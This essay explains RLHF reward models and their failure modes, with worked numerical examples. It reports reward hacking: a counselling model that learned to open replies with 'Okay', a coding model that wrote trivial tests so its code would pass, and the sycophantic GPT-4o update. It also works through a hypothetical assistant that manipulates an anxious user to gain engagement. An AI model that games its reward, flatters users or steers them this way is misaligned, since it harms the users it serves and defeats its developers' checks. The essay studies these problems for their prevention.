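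The program could instead skip uncertain pairs, which would restrict training to familiar material one pair at a time. Or it could ask people to rate them. This would be even slower, but the new ratings would make the reward model more reliable on similar pairs.

This kind of estimate detects only a lack of data. If raters consistently preferred replies with broken web links, as Anthropic's crowdworkers often did, a reward model could learn that preference from plenty of examples, and $u$ would stay low. It would also stay low where raters disagree about familiar material. Xu and colleagues leave such pairs with the reward model, reasoning that a better judge cannot remove a real difference of opinion.

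### Raters who want different things

Suppose that 80% of raters choose a firm letter over a polite one 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose the polite letter 90% of the time. The firm letter wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74% of comparisons, so a well-fitted reward model scores it about 1.05 higher. If the reference model writes both letters equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5, the optimal policy writes the firm letter 89% of the time for everybody, including the minority who would choose it only 10% of the time.

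The reward model's prediction of 74% is correct for a rater drawn at random, and no model can do better without knowing who is rating. But the reward model always favours the firm letter, so it matches 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's.

Two raters drawn at random from these groups would agree about 62% of the time, the same rate as if every rater chose the firm letter 74% of the time. Developers therefore can't tell from an agreement rate, such as the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, whether people apply one standard inconsistently or hold several different standards. To find out, they need several ratings from each person and a record of who gave them.

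Expert raters do not always agree. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how language models respond to people in crisis, with clinicians as raters. When the clinicians labelled individual turns, their agreement was about 0.03 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure for groups of raters on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the same conversations, it was 0.64 when they judged the final reply against a rubric. A rubric makes agreement easier by narrowing the question to the criteria it lists. The researchers withdrew their attempt to measure how replies get worse from turn to turn. Low agreement on individual turns could be a problem for training methods that reward every reply, because people may have no shared view of how good each one was.

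If developers know their raters differ from their users, they can give some ratings more weight. Suppose half of all users, not 20%, prefer polite letters. If developers reweight the ratings to match, the two letters get equal scores and the policy writes each half the time. The policy now matches users' preferences on average, but about half the users still get the kind of letter they like less.

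A reward model that takes the user into account could do better. In this example, it would score the firm letter 2.2 higher for one group and 2.2 lower for the other. Under the same KL penalty, the policy could then write each group's preferred letter about 99% of the time, if its input also identified the user's group.

Some of this information is already in the conversation. A reward model reads the user's messages, so it can favour the polite letter when someone writes that they want to stay on good terms with the landlord. When users don't state a preference, the developer could infer it from their earlier choices. In the example, the chance that a user belongs to the minority rises from 20% to 69% after they pick a polite letter once, and to 95% after they do so again.

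Real preferences can also vary from one request to the next. The same person may want a firm letter about a broken boiler and a polite one about late rent, so a reward model trained on their ratings of boiler letters could misjudge what they want in the rent letter. Scoring responses separately for each user also leaves far fewer ratings to learn from for each one, and for a new user the reward model has to use the average.

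## How training exploits errors in the reward model

A reward model can score most replies accurately and still produce a bad assistant. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those the reward model overrates. As training continues, the policy also drifts towards kinds of replies that no rater judged. The score may then keep rising while the replies get worse. This is called *overoptimisation*, or often reward hacking, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

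### Why the highest scores contain the largest errors

Suppose a reward model's score is a reply's true quality, which has a standard deviation of 1 across replies, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a program writes 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that reply will on average score 1.97 above the mean, of which 1.58 is real quality and 0.39 is error. Although the errors average zero across replies, choosing the highest score favours replies whose errors raise their scores.

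*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed quality and errors. The fraction of any gain in score that is a real improvement in quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance, here 1/1.25, or 80%. The other fifth of the gain is error, but errors of this kind don't make replies worse, because a higher score still means higher quality on average.

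Quality falls only if the reward model's errors change outside the rated data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the replies that raters saw, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that range. A letter to a landlord that gives the dates and describes the fault is better than a two-line one, but the same reward model might give a six-page letter an even higher score. In other experiments, they had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

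### The curve from 2022

Measuring the decline with human raters would have taken a very large number of ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. In reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

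$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and $R$ is the gain over the initial policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. With illustrative values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.4 for $\beta$, the curve runs as follows.

| Distance $d$ | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
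|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 149 |
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

The true reward peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, at a distance of about 4.5. It returns to zero where $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at about 12.2, and the policy is then no better than it was before reinforcement learning. For any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the peak comes at about 37% of the distance to the zero point. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if a run ends with its true reward back at zero, the policy was probably at its best well before the halfway mark.

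Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mostly to failures outside the rated data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ but nearly the same $\alpha$, so they allowed more training before the decline. More ratings also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of ratings made a difference, but going over the same ratings four times made none. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

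Gao and colleagues tried several forms of the formula and kept the one that fitted these experiments and extrapolated best, without deriving it from theory. It can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. They warn that it could fail for more capable policies that actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not do.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Later evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula to DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the logarithm may not matter much. Gao and colleagues had found a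 quadratic, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a program generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The greatest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

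where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. A policy with a small $K$ can't move far enough to favour the best replies. A policy with a large $K$ is limited by what the ratings reveal, since $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, and picking the best from a larger set helps less and less. The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only 3.24.

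If the law held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The rule also implies that training should stop at a KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of ratings, so ten times as many ratings justify only about 2.3 more units.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, though $\log M$ without the square root fitted equally well for the smallest of their three reward models. They selected or reweighted replies from a fixed language model rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so developers can't carry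 the allowance over directly to an ordinary training run.

### A counselling model that learned to say "Okay"

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues documented overoptimisation in dialogue. Four of the five researchers work at the company Sword Health. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to write a counsellor's next reply, using 10,000 samples from real conversations. Their reward model had learned human preferences from about 30,000 examples based on annotations by clinical psychologists.

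To measure quality separately from the reward, they used MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling. A language model plays 50 patients, each in a ten-turn conversation, and a judging model rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. A second experiment, on short stories, used a public reward model and the EQ-Bench benchmark. In the table, "end" is an average over versions of the model from the last 50 of 200 training steps.

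| Training reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, end | Counselling reward-model score, end | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score rose throughout, while the MindEval result fell from 3.69 to 3.39. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. In the other experiment, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rater comparing two replies has little reason to object to one that opens with "Okay", because the habit is a fault only when it recurs over many replies, which nobody compares.

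About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from a single criterion, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Scores on the other four criteria fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points. By these scores, which a language model assigned, the trained model became much more mechanical and somewhat worse as a counsellor.

The reward model overrated questions, among other features. In one conversation, a man said that his wife had made him smile that day and that they had gone for ice cream after her dentist's appointment. The trained model asked what she was like "on that first date", which misread his message. It then asked whether he would rather talk about his family or something else, which left him to choose the subject. The psychologists may well have preferred replies that contained a question, and the reward model may have generalized from this to give high scores to replies with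 several.

This is the opposite of the error in the landlord example, where the reward model scored a useful question too low. The same method can produce both errors because the score depends on how questions looked in the rated pairs.

### Penalties written during training

The method that Baldo and colleagues propose, Dynalize, adds written penalties to the reward while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for flaws in those that scored above average for their prompt. It must find a flaw in replies to at least two prompts before it can write a penalty, such as one for asking two or more distinct questions in a single turn. A smaller model then checks every new reply against all current penalties. The reward becomes

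$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

If the reward model gives 1.4 to a reply with stacked questions and 1.0 to one with a single question, the penalty lowers the first score to 0.9, so the reply with a single question scores higher. The program drops a penalty once no reply in its sample triggers it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties in all. Some rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

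With the penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.84. The same large model, GLM 5.2, had written the penalties, played the patients and judged the results, so its scores might have been biased towards its own preferences. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations, the final lead was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. About half of the lead again came from the criterion about formulaic replies. The lead on the other four criteria averaged about 0.29 points.

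This is good evidence that the penalties reduced repetition, but it is weaker evidence that they made the model a better counsellor. No patient or clinician assessed the results, each comparison used only one run of each kind, and outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment because its conversations and reward model are private. A language model also determined what counted as a flaw. Several penalties target replies that restate at length what the person has said, but some of the psychologists may have valued such replies.

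### Longer episodes and a corrected reward model

Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn training, which averaged scores over up to four replies, did not prevent the problem. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and stacked questions became more common, as before. This happened even though the reward model now saw the earlier replies and could have marked down a fourth "Okay" in a row.

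Every score still came from the same reward model, with the same errors. A longer horizon corrects short-sightedness only if the later rewards are accurate. This reward model had learned to judge single replies, so the experiment doesn't show how one trained on ratings of whole conversations would have performed. Scoring smaller units may make reward errors easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues report that using reward models for individual reasoning steps can lead to severe reward hacking, because their scores are noisier.

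Another experiment tried to remove the errors from the reward model. The researchers built about 15,000 new training pairs from replies written during the earlier run. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. Training also exploited the retrained reward model, mostly in new ways. One new penalty was for very short replies such as "Night.", so the correction may have overshot. Stacked questions also came back, although the new pairs had marked them as worse.

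The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs (78.5% and 78.6%). This accuracy therefore poorly predicts how reliable a reward model will be in training, as Liu and colleagues also warn. But the experiment is not a fair test of collecting new human ratings, because a program chose the new pairs and accepted a reply as the better one only if the old reward model had scored it highly.

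### How errors grow with distance from the ratings

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far a policy's measured result can be from its true value. The limit is the sum of three errors. Two of them come from testing on a finite number of prompts and replies, which matters less as the number of prompts grows, and from *clipping*, the common practice of capping extreme values in the estimate of the KL penalty. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but changes what the policy is trained for, and more data doesn't correct that change.

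The remaining error comes from the reward model. It is at most the reward model's typical error on the rated data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy's prompts and replies move away from that data. The factor is 1 if they haven't moved. Suppose the clarifying question made up 10% of the rated replies to the landlord request, and the policy now asks it every time. The factor is then $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error on the question could be as large as 0.32, which would happen if the reward model was right about both letters and wrong only about the question.

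For a reply that made up one in 10,000 of the rated replies, the factor is 100. The possible error is then larger than the whole scale, so the limit guarantees nothing. Developers also can't calculate the limit without knowing the true reward. It is more useful for explaining why a low average error on rated data gives little protection. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers can either make the reward model more accurate or collect ratings on replies closer to what the policy now writes.

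### Staying close and stopping early

The KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a policy at a given KL divergence earned the same true reward whatever the weight of the penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, which had the same effect as early stopping. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

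The penalty takes little compute, since it needs only the reference model's probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a reference model opened 1% of its replies with "Okay", raising this to 60% would add only about 2.1 to the KL divergence, a tenth of the divergence at which the illustrative curve peaks. A penalty strong enough to prevent this change would also prevent many improvements.

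Early stopping saves computation, but developers have to know when quality has peaked. They can't determine this from the reward model's score, so they have to measure quality another way at regular intervals. If they use human raters, they need about 400 comparisons to estimate one win rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and they have to repeat the test for each version of the policy.

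In the counselling experiment, stopping at the best version would have avoided the fall from 3.69 to 3.39, but the model would still have scored below the 3.84 reached with the penalties. Even 3.69 is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements and so partly reflects luck, as the score of the highest-scoring reply does.

### Several reward models instead of one

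An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same reply. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same ratings, each with different random starting values in its last layer and the data in a different order. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement (the variance of the scores times a constant).

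Suppose the five models give one landlord letter 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.4, and all give another letter 1.4. The first letter has the higher average, 1.6, because of one model's outlying score. By the lowest score, the second letter wins by 1.4 to 1.0. With a constant of 0.5, the charge for disagreement reduces the first letter to 1.19, so the second wins again. (The five models need a common zero point for this to work.)

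Coste and colleagues used a simulated rater and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score from several reward models or subtracting a penalty for their disagreement prevented any decline in quality, even with 12,500 candidates. Averaging the scores did not. In PPO training, the first two methods only reduced the decline, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably lowering quality. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent a decline, and the policy ended up considerably worse.

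Most of the extra computation comes from running five reward models on every reply. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces it by having the models share one network, each with its own final layer. This may make the ensemble less effective, because models that share most of a network are likely to share its errors. The same paper cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when each model is pretrained separately, which takes far more compute. Even then, the models learn from the same ratings. If psychologists usually preferred the reply with a question, all five models could overrate a reply with three questions, and there would be no disagreement to penalize.

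### New ratings of current replies

Collecting new ratings of the current policy's outputs addresses the shift directly, and Anthropic did this roughly every week for its early assistant. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the true reward by $\beta d \log k$ compared with a single round. With the illustrative constants and a distance of 4.5, four rounds would raise it from 1.8 to 4.3. The estimate assumes that each round raises the true reward as much as the first and that the distances add up.

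Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small policy and a simulated rater that compared replies to 1,000 instructions per round. Overoptimisation decreased each round but remained after the fourth, and for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third. The formula would also lead us to expect some shrinking, because $\log k$ grows more slowly as $k$ increases.

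Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on all the ratings so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size, although the training data then grows with every round. Restarting the policy from the model before reinforcement learning was the most robust of the starting points they compared, but it discards the training done in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

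Collecting fresh ratings takes more human time than the other remedies, though this doesn't show up in experiments with simulated raters. Written penalties need no new ratings, but a judging model has to check every reply, and the program can only penalise a habit that has already appeared. The remedies can also be combined, as in the ensemble with a weak KL penalty.

Most of these remedies fail when the reward model predicts the raters correctly but the raters are wrong. Studies with a simulated rater exclude this case because they define the rater's score as the truth, and Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. If people reward flattery (a form of sycophancy), new ratings will show the same preference and all five members of an ensemble will score flattery highly. Written penalties could catch it if the language model that writes them identifies flattery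 as a flaw.

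## Immediate approval, later effects and the risks of longer-term rewards

A user can be pleased with a conversation that later harms them. For example, someone in a dispute with a landlord may get a fierce letter from the assistant, rate the conversation 5 out of 5, and learn two weeks later that the letter relies on a law that doesn't apply to them.

Training on immediate ratings misses later effects. Some appear before the conversation ends, such as the better letter that follows a clarifying question, and developers can capture these with ratings of whole conversations or with simulated users. Others appear in the user's life after the conversation, so a rating of the whole conversation misses them too. Developers could try to reward these later outcomes, but an assistant can also improve a measured outcome by steering the user.

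### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

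The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights on the rewards can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.88 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

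Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. None of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault that the same kind of rating may have caused.

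In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a longer account three days later, OpenAI was more tentative about the cause. It gave an early assessment that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" to have amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

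OpenAI did not disclose how many users took part in the A/B tests, how strongly they preferred the new model, or how much sycophancy increased. Because it released several changes together, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that users can rate a seriously flawed model favourably than that their ratings caused the flaw. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a model over it even when A/B tests look good.

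### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which training makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message states or implies. Suppose a tenant writes, wrongly, that a landlord must always give three months' notice. The reference model agrees with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects the mistake. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. For the ideal policy, the probability of agreement changes by

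$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, agreement scores 1.0, correction scores 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the trained policy agrees 39% of the time. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, it agrees 54% of the time. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small when the reference model almost always gives the same answer. At $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.5$, agreement rises only from 1% to 1.5%.

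When training pressure is weak, comparing the two average scores is enough to predict which kind of reply training will favor. Strong pressure gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1.0, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0.5 and the other 10%, which are unusually warm, score 3.0. Agreement then has the lower average, 0.75. Under the weak pressure that comes with a very strong penalty ($\beta = 5$), training slightly reduces agreement, from 30% to 29%. At $\beta = 0.5$, training raises agreement to 71% despite its lower average score, because the policy learns to write the warm replies.

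The scores come from ratings, and only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups' average scores. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing replies get the higher average score exactly when their average log-odds of winning these comparisons are positive. They can win most of the comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth, they win about 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09. A few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can thus outweigh a mild general preference for agreement.

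Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies. The person who wrote a message is the most likely to hold any false belief in it. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies to their own prompts, as do ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing ratings from people who wrote the prompts with ratings from people who did not.

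To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model was also more sycophantic across all the prompts after PPO training than before. However, the researchers had told a model which side to take in each of the scored replies, so the scores might differ for replies it would write without that instruction.

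Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the first tenant example, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the gap in scores and returns agreement to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to that of ordinary training among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. It does not reduce sycophancy below its original level. A single penalty for all prompts, set so that agreement doesn't rise on average, would be more practical than calculating one for each prompt.

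Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several replies. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors, as happens with reward models. The penalty would also miss flattery that contains no factual error, such as praise for a reckless plan, which was one of the problems with GPT-4o.

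### How users rate conversations that could harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. The paper calls this *disempowerment potential*. Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, most often because the assistant had validated what the user already thought. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

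Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of potential and across topics.

Some of the conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Among these, users who had adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, but the rate was well below average when users had relied on the assistant's moral judgement or acted on its advice against their own values. Users in this second group often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by the assistant and later told the assistant "it wasn't me". Ratings seem to fall when people recognise the harm, and someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to give a low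 rating to the conversation that produced it.

These results have several possible explanations. Users choose whether to rate, and those who ask an assistant to settle their personal affairs may rate more generously in general. Nobody showed the same users a more cautious reply, so the data can't establish that they would have liked it less. A potentially harmful reply may also do no harm, since a person who sends a message drafted by an assistant may be glad that they did.

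Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. On these prompts, the preference model did not show the bias found in users' thumbs ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour either. A steady overall rate could also hide opposite effects on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found. The classifier was also noisy, and sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

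### Rating after the outcome

If people rate too early, they could wait until they know what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this does more than supply missing information. A person who rates advice straight away is partly rating their own prediction of how things will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. In simplified form, the two ways of valuing a conversation are

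$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world and $U(s)$ is how well the user's decision turns out in that state. The left side averages $U(s)$ over the user's beliefs $b$ after the conversation. The right side averages it over a simulator's probabilities $P$, which do not depend on what the assistant wrote.

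Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. An 8K television is worth 1 to the customer, any other television −1, and buying nothing 0. An assistant falsely claims that one model is 8K, and the customer buys it, 90% sure that the claim is true. The conversation is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in foresight but −1 in hindsight. An honest answer would lead the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0 by both measures. Ratings therefore favour the lie if they are given immediately and the honest answer if they are given after the outcome is known.

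Liang and colleagues built such tasks for shopping, restaurants and university courses. The assistant could see the features and prices of three options, and the user had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. When the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of users' decisions fell. In the shopping task the value became negative, partly because the assistant claimed features that products lacked. When the assistant instead trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), both satisfaction and real value rose.

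They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each participant had a shopping requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
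|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before the outcome, so an A/B test like OpenAI's, which records users' reactions at the time, could not have distinguished them. Yet one led to nearly three times as much regret as the other.

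The study tested an unusually easy case. Participants pursued goals set by the researchers in ten prepared scenarios, and a single fact determined whether a purchase was good. Whether someone should have left their partner is harder to judge, because no single fact decides it and the answer may take years to emerge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

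The simulator can also be wrong. The assistant gains nothing by misleading the user about the outcome, because the simulator's predictions don't depend on the assistant's claims. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that threatening letters get boilers repaired, training will still favour threatening letters. The study's participants also learned the true outcome, but the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs never did, and asking them again a month later might have produced the same thumbs-up.

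### Rewards an assistant can earn by changing the user

A reward for later effects makes any reply that improves the measurement more likely, however it does so. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) encountered a simple form of this problem in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. To avoid asking people for ratings, they trained small chatbots on signs of enjoyment in the conversation itself. The rewards covered how long the user kept talking, whether the user's messages were positive, how often the user typed "ha", and how closely the chatbot's replies matched the user's messages in meaning. The chatbot also earned a reward for asking questions, which the researchers regarded as part of good listening. Its value estimates extended past the end of each reply to the user's response and later turns.

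One chatbot trained without a KL penalty asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The reward for questions was the easiest to exploit because the chatbot could earn it without any cooperation from the user. Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became cheerful, polite and supportive. Users responded to them more positively than to the chatbot before reinforcement learning, but did not rate the quality of the conversation higher.

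Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate chatbot on each reward and had crowdworkers rate it on five 7-point scales. The chatbot rewarded for positive sentiment scored highest, with 15.4 out of 35, while the one rewarded for conversation length scored 13.6. The chatbot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0, which the researchers attribute to how rarely people voted. The uncertainty in each score is about 1.5 to 2 points, so the ranking is only suggestive.

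Those chatbots were too limited to manipulate anyone, but a capable assistant has more options. Suppose developers reward an assistant for how much a person uses it over the following month. The assistant exaggerates the danger of talking to the landlord directly. This loses 0.1 in reward because it makes the user uncomfortable, but the anxious user then comes back often enough to earn the assistant 0.95. The clarifying question in the earlier example had the same figures, so the update makes both replies more likely by the same amount. Training on single replies would discourage both. A longer horizon reinforces useful questions and manipulation through the same mechanism, so training can only distinguish between them through what developers choose to measure.

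Asking users for their verdict a month later is better than counting visits, but the assistant can influence that verdict too. For example, it could help a user get a broken boiler repaired, or persuade them that a cold flat is normal. If the developers ask only whether the user has any regrets, both approaches could receive the highest rating. Checking whether the boiler works would distinguish them, but many of the problems people bring to an assistant have no equivalent check.

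### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to keep training short-sighted and put the foresight into the reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, judges how useful an action is likely to be later on, and must do so without seeing what it actually led to. The two training objectives for an action $a$ in situation $s$ are

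$$\text{ordinary:}\ \max_a\ r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge 1} \gamma^{j} r_j\Big] \qquad\quad \text{MONA:}\ \max_a\ r(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where the $r_j$ are the rewards actually collected at later steps, $\gamma$ discounts them, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. With a good overseer, a clarifying question still does well. It earns −0.1 at once and 0.95 in approval, because the overseer can see what the answer would be good for. The exaggerated warning about the landlord earns −0.1 and no approval. The overseer doesn't have to recognise it as manipulation, only to see no benefit in it.

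In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little, and another for code that passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the reward for the code, so the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did much better on the thorough tests, although nothing in its training detected the trick.

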